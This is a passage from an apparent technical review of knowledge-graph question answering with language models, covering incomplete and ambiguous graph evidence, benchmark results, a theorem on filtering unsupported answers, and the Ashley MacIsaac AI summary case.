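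F1 was 0.579 with no replacement and 0.583 with full replacement, a difference of 0.003 before rounding (95 per cent interval −0.019 to 0.031). Replacement also made no measurable difference on the 48 questions that the models could not answer unaided, so the models were probably not using memory to make up for lost accuracy. Only the citations got worse. The share of cited triples that matched the prompt fell from 0.914 to 0.888, and models cited irrelevant triples somewhat more often.

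The experiment replaced one kind of clutter with another, so it does not show that clutter is harmless. The original extra triples described entities near the one in the question, while their replacements described something unrelated. In the Northgate example, a model could easily mistake Dana Cole's triple for the answer because Northgate Holdings has a similar name and the relation is right. It would be much less likely to make that mistake with a triple about an unrelated university.

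A separate test of prompt length gives better evidence on this. On 77 questions, the six models scored 0.752 with the answer path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, and the differences were within the margin of error. Nearby facts did little harm there, though the interval for the change from the path alone to 25 triples ran from a loss of 0.075 to a gain of 0.029. Another test increased the prompt from 50 to 200 triples and found no effect, but the added triples again came from other questions.

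Canedo measured how irrelevant triples changed F1, which stayed at about 0.58, so the answers were far from perfect with or without those triples. These results therefore conflict less than they seem to with the KG-Guard data, in which about four in ten returned names were wrong even when a gold answer was in the subgraph. Several differences could still explain why over-selection was so common in the KG-Guard data.

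Llama-4-Scout is weaker than Canedo's best models, but that cannot fully explain the difference. Llama 2 7B, which is weaker still, returned a smaller share of wrong names when Zhang and colleagues gave it exactly the triples it needed.

Retrieval probably matters more. Canedo guaranteed that the path to the answer was present, whereas Sawczyn and colleagues checked only for the answer's node. The number of triples is an unlikely cause, because the WebQSP test subgraphs averaged 20, fewer than half as many as Canedo's.

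Scoring also contributes. The KG-Guard labels depend on gold sets that are often faulty, while Canedo's word-based F1 combines wrong names with omitted ones, so readers can't tell how many of the returned names were wrong. Running Llama-4-Scout on Canedo's subgraphs and labelling each returned name would separate these causes. Until then, the safest reading is that unrelated facts do little harm once the answer path is in the prompt, and that having only the answer's node there is little guarantee of a correct answer.

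### Facts that a system could still work out

Sometimes a graph lacks a fact but contains others that imply it. If the graph has no triple for Justin Bieber's brother, a system could still find him by looking for another child of Bieber's father. Zhou and colleagues built the BRINK benchmark around such cases and presented it at the EACL conference in March 2026. Earlier tests deleted triples at random or along the path to the answer, which can make a question impossible to answer. A wrong answer might then reflect the deletion rather than the system's reasoning.

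BRINK avoids this as follows:

1. A program called AMIE3 searches the graph for rules of the form "if these triples hold, this other triple probably holds too". The researchers kept a rule only if its conclusion was in the graph in at least 30 per cent of the cases that met its conditions.
2. For each rule, they took up to 30 cases in which the conditions and the conclusion were all in the graph. They deleted the conclusion and kept the conditions.
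3. GPT-4 wrote a question about each deleted triple.
4. The gold answers came from the full graph, so a question could have several, and the one whose triple had gone was the "hard" answer.

The researchers did this for a synthetic graph of family relations, a part of Freebase, and a part of Wikidata with more than 20 million triples.

In some of these cases, the remaining facts don't prove the missing one. Under one rule in the family graph, if person 139 is the father of person 14, and person 205 is the uncle of person 14, then 205 is the brother of 139. But 205 could instead be the brother of 14's mother. The benchmark counts the inference as correct because the full graph confirms it, and a careful system that returned "unknown" would get no credit. Zhou and colleagues checked that the questions were answerable by supplying the relevant triples and the rule. GPT-3.5-turbo then found the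 missing answer in 84 to 88 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 90 to 94 per cent. This shows that the models can apply a rule they are given, which is easier than finding the triples and deciding whether the rule is safe to apply.

Every system did worse at recovering the hard answers once the triples for those answers were missing. El Khatib and Difallah list the clearest figures, F1 scores on the Wikidata questions, alongside a result for their own system, Explore-over-Graph. All four systems in this table used GPT-3.5-turbo without training on question-answering data.

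| System | Complete graph | Incomplete graph |
|---|---|---|
| StructGPT | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Think-on-Graph | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Explore-over-Graph | 0.71 | 0.52 |

StructGPT, Plan-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph each lost about half of their score when the needed fact was missing. RoG and GNN-RAG, which are trained on questions and answers, lost less, with one falling from 0.78 to 0.62 and the other from 0.79 to 0.68. RoG used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, so training for the task made up for a good deal of weakness in the model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on incomplete graphs teaches a system to use indirect paths. Such training may also tie the system too closely to the patterns in its training data. RoG did worse than Plan-on-Graph on symmetric relations, the simplest kind, where "A is B's sibling" implies "B is A's sibling".

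About 70 per cent of the failures occurred because the system never retrieved an alternative path to the answer. In the other 30 per cent, it retrieved a path but still answered wrongly. In one example of over-selection, the question asked for Ian Holm's spouse. The system retrieved a triple that named Penelope Wilton, along with many triples about actors nominated for awards and their types of union, and answered "Marriage".

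The Wikidata scores above come from runs with ordinary entity names, so models could answer from memory instead of the graph. As described earlier, the systems did worse when Zhou and colleagues replaced the names with arbitrary numbers. That version is closer to a private graph, because a model can't have learned anything about "entity 39" in training.

### Filling the gap from memory or from the graph

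Some systems try to supply the missing fact themselves. Generate-on-Graph, from 2024, prompts the language model to write missing triples from what it has learned while it explores the graph. This works only if the model has learned the fact. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on the family graph with numbers for names, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 60 to 58 per cent, but the share in which it found the hard answer fell from about 58 to 16 per cent. It still named the brothers whose triples were in the graph but omitted the one whose triple was missing. The paper does not name the model used in this test.

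El Khatib and Difallah's Explore-over-Graph looks for the missing fact in the patterns of the graph itself. A language model first splits the question into sub-questions. Suppose that one of them asks for Prince William's spouse and that the triple is missing. The system then proceeds in three steps:

- It lists the relations attached to Prince William in the graph, and adds relations that are common among entities of the same type. The score for a relation r and an entity type t is F(t, r) / Σₖ F(t, k), where F counts how often the two occur together. "Spouse" is common among people, so it becomes a candidate even though William has no such triple. The language model discards the relations that do not fit the question.
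- A separate model, trained on the graph's existing triples, scores entities as possible spouses. This technique is called link prediction.
- The language model selects from the highest-scoring entities and decides whether the resulting path answers the question or the search should continue.

To test this, the researchers removed 40 per cent of the triples on the answer paths for WebQSP and CWQ questions. The scores are the percentage of questions for which the model gave a correct answer, even if it also gave wrong ones.

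| Benchmark and model | No graph | Think-on-Graph, 40% removed | Generate-on-Graph, 40% removed | Explore-over-Graph, 40% removed | Explore-over-Graph, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.0 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 77.6 | 83.7 |
| WebQSP, GPT-4 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 80.3 | 83.5 | 85.7 |
| WebQSP, GPT-5.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | not tested | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| WebQSP, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 78.6 | not tested | 85.4 | 89.2 |
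| CWQ, GPT-3.5-turbo | 54.1 | 37.9 | 44.3 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| CWQ, GPT-4 | 55.5 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 64.7 | 72.0 |
| CWQ, GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 74.1 | not tested | 75.9 | 80.5 |
| CWQ, Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8 | 68.2 | not tested | 68.8 | 77.6 |

Every model tested lost accuracy when triples were missing, including the stronger ones. The newest models in this section's experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are not among the strongest models of late 2026.

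On WebQSP, all four models did better from memory alone than with Think-on-Graph and an incomplete graph, although the difference for GPT-5.5 was only half a point. El Khatib and Difallah write that memory alone falls well below their system, which is true in most cases when the graph is complete. With 40 per cent of the triples removed, their system's lead ranges from 1.6 points with GPT-3.5-turbo to 9.2 points with GPT-4 on CWQ, and it is only 1.9 points with GPT-5.5 on CWQ. The benchmark questions are about public facts, so much of the apparent success with an incomplete graph could come from memory. On questions about a private graph, models would score close to zero from memory alone.

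Explore-over-Graph beat Generate-on-Graph by about 11 points with GPT-3.5-turbo but by only 3 or 4 with GPT-4, presumably because a model that has memorized more facts can generate better triples. Its advantage over generating triples from memory could shrink further on public facts with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, but nobody has run that comparison. The Generate-on-Graph scores, and the Think-on-Graph scores for the two older models, come from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up may affect the comparison.

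Without link prediction, the WebQSP score with GPT-3.5-turbo at 40 per cent removal drops from 77.6 to 62.0. Link prediction also becomes less accurate as more triples are removed. On average, the correct entity ranked second among the candidates in the complete graph, fifteenth with 40 per cent of the triples removed and fifty-first with 80 per cent removed. As a result, most of the remaining errors come from failing to find the answer. On WebQSP with 80 per cent removed, about 26 per cent of all questions failed because the answer never appeared among the retrieved paths, and about 2 per cent because the language model did not select an answer that did appear.

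The two approaches also fail in different ways. A model writing triples from memory can invent a person or supply an outdated fact. Link prediction can only propose entities that already have a node, so its mistakes are false relationships between real entities. It could restore Tom Berg's directorship if that triple went missing, but it could never propose Li Wen, who has no node. El Khatib and Difallah report how often the right entity or relation remains after each step, but not how many false triples the system adds, which matters just as much to a user who sees only the final list.

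Abdallah and colleagues also found that candidates from the graph worked better than the model's memory, on 1,000 questions whose answers they had removed from four graphs. Their system, GLOW, trains a small network on the graph for each type of question, such as "What species does this protein come from?", and passes the network's top candidates to a language model. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accuracy on one-step questions was 30 per cent from memory, 48 per cent with Generate-on-Graph and 83 per cent with GLOW. On two-step questions, it was 19, 29 and 42 per cent, and supplying the surrounding facts without the network's candidates did slightly better, at 44 per cent. Each question had a fixed set of options, one of them correct, which is easier than an open search, and models got no credit for abstaining.

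A database query can also draw on a language model's memory. *GenSPARQL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the SPARQL query language so that a query can call a language model for values missing from the graph, then match the generated names to existing nodes. In an evaluation with three open-weight models, the matching step linked 83 per cent of the named entities to nodes, with one incorrect match. A generated fact can still be false even if the name in it is matched to the right node. The paper's demonstration lets users inspect which values the model generated.

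## What a missing fact does and does not show

Instead of trying to fill gaps in the graph, a system can check the model's answers and drop any name that the retrieved triples do not support. In the Northgate example, this would correctly drop Ivo Petrov but wrongly drop Li Wen. Li and Song (2026) prove in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* that no rule based only on the retrieved evidence can always avoid both keeping false answers and dropping true ones. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no estimate of how common these mistakes are.

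### Two worlds with the same evidence

The proof has three premises:

1. The rule uses only the question, the retrieved evidence and the proposed answer.
2. Two different states of the world can produce the same retrieved evidence.
3. The proposed answer is true in one of those worlds and false in the other, and the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it.

Because the rule has the same inputs in both worlds, it must give the same result in both. It therefore either keeps a false answer in one world or rejects a true answer in the other.

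Take two versions of the Northgate case. In world A, Li Wen has joined the board and Petrov has not. In world B, Petrov has joined and Li Wen has not. Nobody has updated the graph in either world, so the retriever returns the same four director triples. A rule may treat the two names differently, which leaves four possibilities:

| Rule | Mistakes in world A | Mistakes in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both names | Keeps Petrov | Keeps Li Wen |
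| Reject both names | Loses Li Wen | Loses Petrov |
| Keep only Li Wen | None | Keeps Li Wen, loses Petrov |
| Keep only Petrov | Keeps Petrov, loses Li Wen | None |

Keeping only Li Wen works perfectly in world A, but nothing in the triples favours that rule over its opposite.

Deciding at random does not help either. If a rule keeps each unsupported name with probability p, it keeps a false name with probability p and loses a true one with probability 1 − p, so lowering one risk raises the other by the same amount. A better search algorithm working on the same triples would have the same problem, because the triples lack the information needed to tell true names from false ones.

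The theorem shows that no rule can be perfect, but an imperfect one may still be useful. If nine in ten unsupported names are false, rejecting all of them is right nine times in ten. Whether that is good enough depends on how harmful it is to lose a true answer.

### Information that could separate the worlds

The most obvious objection is that a language model also retains information from its training. If the press reported Li Wen's appointment before training ended, the model may have retained that fact in world A but not in world B, in which case the first premise fails because the system has more to go on than the triples. This information helps only if it differs between the two worlds. If the appointment is recent or was never public, the information is the same in both, and the proof applies again with it counted as part of the evidence.

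Memory is also an unreliable check on public facts, at least in smaller models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could judge whether triples were true. From memory and with a simple prompt, the models had F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.74 for identifying false triples in the FactBench dataset, but only 0.29 to 0.36 in a sample from the public graph DBpedia.

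In a third sample, from the graph YAGO, the scores for false triples were about 0.02, largely because so few of the triples were false. The scores for true triples are more informative, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.48, which implies that it accepted only about a third of them. A system that used the model's memory as a filter would have discarded most of the correct facts. Stronger models would probably do better on public facts like these.

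Another objection is that the system could search further, for example on the web. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) criticises two earlier fact-checking systems, FactKG and ClaimPKG, for assuming that the evidence must be in the graph, and adds a web search when the graph does not cover enough. A search that found Northgate's announcement of the appointment would settle the matter. In tests by Shami and colleagues, web evidence raised the scores for false triples to 0.80–0.90 on FactBench, but only to 0.33–0.39 on DBpedia.

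Searching helps less when the facts are private. *AgentKGV* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, check triples from memory, after one document search, and after training to search repeatedly. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for true and false triples.

| Triples | Memory only | One search | Trained to search repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts with rare relations | 0.656 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
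| A Korean company's graph | 0.483 | 0.392 | 0.608 |

The company graph is the closest of these cases to Northgate. Human annotators had judged 337 of its triples true and 114 false, so tossing a coin would score about 0.47, almost the same as the model scored from memory. With a single search it scored worse, perhaps partly because the researchers counted a missing verdict as "false". These results come from only 451 triples in one company's graph, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

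Some true facts also have no supporting text. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) deleted known triples from a graph, let two systems propose replacements, and searched 6,040 Wikipedia articles for support. For 76 to 96 per cent of the correct replacements in the main tests, no single passage stated the fact. Many apparent matches were accidental. For a triple about where English is spoken, the only text that linked English with Cyprus was a mention of "James II of Cyprus". The search did not combine passages or use tables, and a wider search might find more support.

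In one of these tests, text supported only 4 per cent of the correct triples and the same share of the incorrect ones, so a lack of support did not help identify the false ones. The researchers' own system, which takes candidates from text and rejects those it cannot verify, added a larger share of correct triples than a system that generates them from memory. When the researchers had deleted 40 per cent of the relevant triples, the shares were 15 against 3 per cent on CWQ and 21 against 14 per cent on WebQSP. But 24 to 50 per cent of the triples that the researchers' system rejected were correct.

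Those rejections did little harm to the final answers. Accepting every rejected triple would have made the correct answer reachable for only 3 to 5 per cent of the questions that the system got wrong. Most of the rejected triples did not matter because the system could reach the answer without them. Li Wen's case is different because the missing triple is itself the answer.

### Relations that are known to be complete

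The strongest objection concerns relations for which somebody has certified that the graph is complete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes completeness assertions, which state that the graph contains every true triple of a given form, such as (anyone, director of, Northgate Ltd). If that assertion is correct, worlds A and B cannot have the same graph, because the new director's triple would have to be there. A person without such a triple is therefore not a director.

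Li and Song accept this exception and consider outright rejection justified when the evidence is complete for the entities, relations and period in question. The evidence here means what the system retrieves, so certifying that the whole graph is complete is not enough if the retriever can miss some of the directors.

Certificates can be quite simple. *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (2016) proposes statements that cover all values of one property for one entity, along with a tool for adding them to Wikidata. But somebody still has to check each list, so Razniewski and colleagues also survey ways of inferring completeness:

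- The partial completeness assumption treats a list as complete if it has at least one entry. This works well for relations with a single value, such as place of birth. For Northgate's directors it would be wrong, because the graph already has three and would therefore rule out Li Wen.
- A cardinality assertion gives the true number of entries. If an official register said that Northgate had three directors, the graph's three would look complete. One of them is Shaw, though, who has left. The method depends on the stored facts being correct.
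- Several weak signals can be combined, such as how well known an entity is and whether its list has stopped changing. This predicted completeness with an F1 of at least 0.9 for nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was "spouse".

A wrong assumption about completeness can make a system reject true answers. Kang and colleagues' system, for example, treats certain relations, including "spouse", as having only one value. If the graph records only one of a person's marriages, the system will reject a correct triple about another.

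### Four evidence statuses

A checker that only accepts or rejects answers has no way to express the difference between a missing fact and a false one. Li and Song use four statuses instead:

| Status | Meaning | Northgate example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Reliable evidence matches the claim | Ana Ruiz is a director |
| Contradicted | Reliable evidence is incompatible with the claim | Paul Shaw is a director, if the graph recorded his departure |
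| Unsupported | The evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim | Li Wen, Ivo Petrov or Dana Cole is a director |
| Out of schema | The graph has no way to express the claim | Ruiz opposed the merger, if no relation covers board votes |

Without a record of his departure, Shaw counts as supported. Cole is unsupported but not contradicted, because a director of Northgate Holdings could also be a director of Northgate Ltd.

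A claim's status also affects what the system should do next. For an unsupported claim, Li and Song recommend searching again, verifying the claim elsewhere or abstaining. Searching the same graph again cannot help with an out-of-schema claim, because the graph cannot store that kind of fact.

Contradictions are harder to find than support because most graphs store only positive facts. There are too many true negative statements to list, such as one for every person who is not on Northgate's board. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result. A detector that learns only from true statements generally cannot work out whether a model hallucinates, even with unlimited examples, but it eventually can if it also learns from false statements labelled as false.

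This does not get around Li and Song's theorem. In Karbasi and colleagues' mathematical model, the detector eventually receives a label for every possible statement, including the one about Petrov. Labels for other companies' directors would not reveal who joined Northgate's board.

### Deleting an answer or lowering its probability

Li and Song compare two ways of using the evidence. Hard filtering deletes every candidate that does not match the evidence well enough. Soft reweighting makes such candidates less likely but leaves them available for further checks. The new probability of a candidate answer a is

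p_λ(a) = p(a) · exp(−λE(a)) / Z

where:

- p(a) is the prior probability, which the language model gives the answer before the graph is taken into account.
- E(a) is the "energy", a number that measures how badly the answer fits the evidence. Zero is a perfect fit.
- λ is zero or more and sets how strongly the evidence counts. At λ = 0 the evidence has no effect.
- Z is the sum of p(a) · exp(−λE(a)) over all the candidates, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

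Suppose a user asks for the name of one current director, and the graph does record Shaw's departure. The priors and energies below are invented, but they follow Li and Song's principle that a contradiction should be penalized more heavily than a missing fact.

| Candidate | Prior | Energy | Soft, λ = 2 | Soft, λ = 5 | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz (supported) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.845 | 0.991 | 1 |
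| Li Wen (unsupported) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.114 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Ivo Petrov (unsupported) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Paul Shaw (contradicted) | 0.30 | 3 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0 |

For Li Wen at λ = 2, 0.30 × exp(−2) = 0.0406, and dividing by Z = 0.3549 gives 0.114. Raising λ brings the result closer to that of the hard filter, and Li and Song show that soft reweighting converges to the hard filter as the penalty goes to infinity.

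Li Wen is three times as likely as Petrov both before and after soft reweighting, because the evidence is the same for both and cannot change their relative probability. Li Wen ranks higher only because of the model's memory. If the model had wrongly ranked Petrov higher, he would have remained higher after reweighting. Soft reweighting therefore does not get around the theorem, although it does keep Li Wen as a candidate for a second search. It also cannot add a name that the model never proposed, because reweighting leaves a prior of zero at zero.

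Under this formula, with λ = 2 and an energy difference of 1, a supported answer ranks above an unsupported one only if the model's prior favoured the unsupported answer by less than exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1.

A missing fact can lower an answer's weight without deleting the answer only if the answer's energy E stays finite. If the system measures fit by looking for a matching path and finds none, E is infinite and the weight exp(−λE) is zero, which deletes the answer just as a hard filter would. Li and Song therefore cap the energy of unsupported answers. They suggest a higher cap where retrieval is known to be nearly complete, since a missing fact is stronger evidence against an answer there. They don't give values for the cap or for λ, so developers would have to find them by testing.

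### How retrieval limits a hard filter

A hard filter that requires a complete answer path can keep a correct answer only if the retriever finds such a path. Its chance of keeping the answer is therefore at most the retrieval coverage. For an answer that depends on a single path of k triples, each retrieved independently with probability c₁, c₂ and so on, the limit is

coverage = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

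If an answer depends on three triples and the retriever finds each with probability 0.9, it finds all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.73. The filter would therefore lose the correct answer at least 27 per cent of the time. With five triples, it would lose the answer at least 41 per cent of the time.

The product applies only when there is a single path and its triples are missed independently. If two separate paths led to the answer, each with a 0.73 chance of retrieval, the chance of finding at least one would be 0.93. Real failures often happen together. For example, if entity linking picks the wrong company, every triple is lost. If this error were the only cause of failure and occurred one time in ten, the retriever would find each triple 90 per cent of the time, but coverage would be 0.9 however many triples the path had, and a second path from the same company would not raise it.

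With the CWQ subgraphs in the KG-Guard data, a hard filter could keep a gold answer for at most 40 per cent of questions.

### Checking each condition in the question

Kitzelmann's checker applies the same distinction between missing and contradicted facts to the separate conditions in a question. The question "Which compounds treat disease D but do not cause side effect S?" has three. The answer must be a compound, it must treat D, and it must not cause S. The checker marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unknown:

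| Condition | The graph has the triple or type | The graph does not |
|---|---|---|
| Type: is a compound | Satisfied | Violated |
| Relation: treats D | Satisfied | Unknown |
| Exclusion: does not cause S | Violated | Unknown |

The checker removes only candidates that violate a condition. It then gives each remaining candidate a support score, which is the number of satisfied conditions divided by the number that could be satisfied. Only the type and relation conditions count towards this score. An exclusion can never be satisfied, because a missing side effect may be unrecorded.

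The checker returns the compounds that it cannot rule out, which is a compromise between two stricter policies. Under the closed-world assumption, a system would treat every compound without a recorded side effect as safe. Under a strict open-world reading, it could not return any compound, since any of them might have an unrecorded side effect. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens, which would have to return nothing because any winner might have a US citizenship that the graph is missing.

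Kitzelmann tested it on Hetionet, a biomedical graph, using questions with and without an exclusion. In a second test, he removed 10 per cent of the relevant "treats" and "causes" triples.

| Question | Precision before | Precision after | Precision after, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which compounds treat D? | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Which compounds treat D but do not cause S? | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

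The checker was much more useful for questions with an exclusion, because it could reject compounds based on their recorded side effects. Removing triples hid some of those side effects, and precision fell. For the simpler question, the checker could reject only entities of the wrong type.

These figures are weak evidence of how the checker would perform on a real model's answers. Kitzelmann simulated the candidate lists by taking the correct answers from the graph and adding wrong ones, so the precision before and after checking depends on which wrong answers he added. Recall was 1.0 by construction, because every list contained all the correct answers and nothing would cause the checker to remove any of them.

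The support scores have the same weakness. Correct answers averaged 1.0, but they came from the graph's own "treats" triples, so they were certain to satisfy both scored conditions. With a tenth of those triples removed, their average fell to 0.95, which is what the formula gives. Wrong answers averaged 0.42 without an exclusion and 0.74 with one. The 0.42 appears to include candidates that the checker had already removed, because any candidate that passes the type condition scores at least 0.5.

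A high score can also mislead. A compound that treats the disease gets a score of 1 even if the graph has no information about the side effect the user wants to avoid. A doctor who took that score to mean that the compound meets all the conditions would wrongly conclude that the graph rules out the side effect. A system could prevent this mistake by reporting the unknown condition separately.

For Northgate, the conditions are that the answer is a person and is a director of Northgate Ltd. Ruiz and Shaw both score 1, so the checker doesn't detect the outdated triple. It can rank an over-selected answer such as Cole, who scores 0.5, below Ruiz, but it can't remove her because the graph contains no evidence that she isn't a director. The method doesn't cover Li Wen and Petrov, because it assumes that every candidate has a node in the graph.

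## Ambiguous evidence and answers about the wrong entity

The checks described so far compare an answer with the facts about the company the system picked, which may not be the company the user meant. If the user had typed only "Northgate", two companies in the graph would fit, and a system that picked the wrong one could give an answer that passes every check.

A question can be ambiguous about a name, about a relation, or about what the user intends by the rest of the wording:

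| Ambiguous part | Question | Possible meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Who are the directors of Northgate? | Northgate Ltd or Northgate Holdings |
| Relation | Who runs Northgate Ltd? | Its directors, its chief executive or its owners |
| Intended reading | Who was a director of Northgate Ltd in 2025? | At any time that year, or for the whole year |

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Robert Borden held the office until July, when Arthur Meighen took over, so either name can be correct depending on what "in 1920" means.

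### A supported answer about the wrong company

Suppose the linker keeps only Northgate Holdings. The retriever finds the triple (Dana Cole, director of, Northgate Holdings), and the system answers, "The current director of Northgate is Dana Cole." This is wrong for a user who meant Northgate Ltd, but it looks fully supported. Li and Song's scheme would label it "supported". It would also meet both conditions in Kitzelmann's checker, because Cole is a person and a director of the company the linker picked. If the system quotes its evidence, the triple will be real and correct. The only sign of the mistake is the word "Holdings", which the answer omits.

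Keeping both companies doesn't help if the extractor then merges the results. To set aside missing and outdated facts, assume that the graph is up to date, so that Northgate Ltd has Ruiz, Berg and Li Wen as directors and Northgate Holdings has only Cole. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Answer | User meant Northgate Ltd | User meant Northgate Holdings | Scored against both readings together |
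|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz, Berg, Li Wen | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 3/4 |
| Cole | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1/4 |
| All four in one list | 3/4, 1 | 1/4, 1 | 1, 1 |

The merged list contains wrong names whichever company the user meant. A benchmark that pools the gold answers for both companies would still give the list a perfect score. It would also give full precision to a system that picked the wrong company without mentioning the ambiguity.

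### The Google summary about Ashley MacIsaac

In December 2025, Google's AI Overview, a summary sometimes shown above search results, appears to have confused two people in this way. It falsely described the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) lists the assertions he complained of, including that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of internet luring involving a child. CBC's *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026) also describes the label as false.

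MacIsaac learned of the summary when a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with it and cancelled his concert, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025). He said the content came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, and that Google had apologised. The First Nation also apologised. He sued Google in February 2026 but ended the suit on 29 July, 105.9 The Region (2026) reported.

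The shared-surname explanation comes mainly from MacIsaac, although Godin also wrote in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* that the information was about a different person, from Newfoundland. Google Canada was less specific, saying in a statement reported by Seek Your Sounds that it uses cases of misinterpreted online content to improve the system. It is unknown whether a knowledge graph was involved.

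If MacIsaac's account is right, the evidence was ambiguous even though the question was clear. Someone who searches for a fiddler by his full name means one person, so asking which MacIsaac they meant would not have helped. The system needed to check that the articles were about him, for example by comparing first names, ages and occupations. Checking each sentence against its source would not have been enough, because the articles could have been accurate about the other man.

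A well-built knowledge graph makes it easier to check identity because each person has a separate node with a birth date and an occupation. But software that builds a graph from articles can merge two people into one node, much as it might merge "butterfly" with "adult butterflies". The graph would then contain the false claim as a triple, and a checker would accept it.

### The right entity and the wrong relation

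A model can also find the right entity and then follow the wrong link from it. *Enrich-on-Graph* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the currency used where Astrid Fischel Volio, a Costa Rican politician, holds office. The question takes two steps, from the politician to her jurisdiction and from there to its currency, but in Freebase the same route takes four triples and passes through a node named by a code and through a job title. The final relation is also labelled "monetary value", not "currency". The model correctly identified Costa Rica but answered "United States Dollar", which was also in the graph, instead of the Costa Rican colón.

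Li and colleagues blame two mismatches between the graph and the question. The graph contains many irrelevant facts, such as the politician's education, and it arranges the relevant facts differently from the question. Their system uses GPT-4o mini to split the question into simpler ones and keeps the 300 triples that best match them. The model then adds triples worded more like the original question, including one that links the politician directly to Costa Rica.

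| F1 | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 47.9 | 64.1 |
| Filtering only | 50.9 | 67.2 |
| Filtering and added triples | 65.1 | 74.1 |

Removing irrelevant facts helped a little, and adding triples helped much more. Some of that gain may come from the model's memory, since the method uses that memory by design to write the new triples.

Rewording a relation can also change its meaning. One worked example in the system's prompt starts from a triple giving Michelle Bachelet's nationality as Chilean and adds another stating that she held an appointed government position in Chile. The added triple is true because Bachelet was a minister there, but it does not follow from her nationality. The same step would produce a false triple for anyone who took office abroad, and the extractor would then find that triple to be an exact match for the question.

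### Questions with several correct answers

*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li et al., 2025) tests whether models notice that a name has several meanings when the question also takes several steps to answer. The benchmark has 3,600 questions, half of them with an ambiguous name. A program builds each question from Wikidata by chaining operations such as finding a film's cast, keeping only award winners, or intersecting two lists. If a name is ambiguous, the program runs the same chain for every entity that shares it. GPT-5-mini then writes the chain as an ordinary question.

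One ambiguous question is "Which films were directed by one of the cast members of City of God?" The gold answers are two films if the title refers to the 2002 film, and four different ones if it refers to the 2011 film. On average, the ambiguous questions have 3.3 readings and take 3.7 steps.

Ji and colleagues gave ten models a Wikipedia search tool and told them to list the answers separately for each plausible reading of the question. GPT-5 did best. The researchers also tried three additions: having the model first rewrite the question once for each meaning it could think of, letting it query Wikidata in SPARQL, and having it keep only the relevant parts of the retrieved text. The third addition changed GPT-5's scores by at most 0.04 and is not in the table.

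| GPT-5 with | Ambiguous name? | Precision | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | No | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Text search | Yes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Rewritten questions added | No | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Rewritten questions added | Yes | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Graph query tool added | No | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Graph query tool added | Yes | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

With text search alone, ambiguity hardly changed precision but cut recall from 0.71 to 0.48. A model that chose one reading without saying so would produce this pattern, because the scores combine all the valid readings. Some sample answers clearly do this. When asked which actors in the film *The Island* have had an Academy Award nomination, Qwen2.5-7B chose the 1980 film and named only Michael Caine, while GPT-5 gave separate lists for the 1980 and 2005 films. The benchmark's precision counts Caine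 as correct, even though he is a wrong answer for a user who meant the 2005 film.

The rewriting step raised recall by 0.13 on ambiguous questions but by only 0.03 on the others, so GPT-5 could evidently identify meanings that it hadn't searched for. It still missed about two-fifths of the answers. Ji and colleagues attribute 71 per cent of GPT-5's failures with text search alone to answers that never appeared in the retrieved documents.

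The collapse with the graph tool is surprising because the gold answers came from Wikidata, so a correct query should have found most of them. Ji and colleagues mainly blame queries with syntax errors or the wrong identifiers for entities and relations. The prompt offered no tool for looking up identifiers and no description of the graph's structure. The newer models that Cazzaro and colleagues tested received such a description and scored far higher, though on other benchmarks. The drop is therefore probably due more to the difficulty of writing SPARQL unaided than to a weakness of graphs as a source. It is also unclear why the models didn't use text search instead, since they still had access to it.

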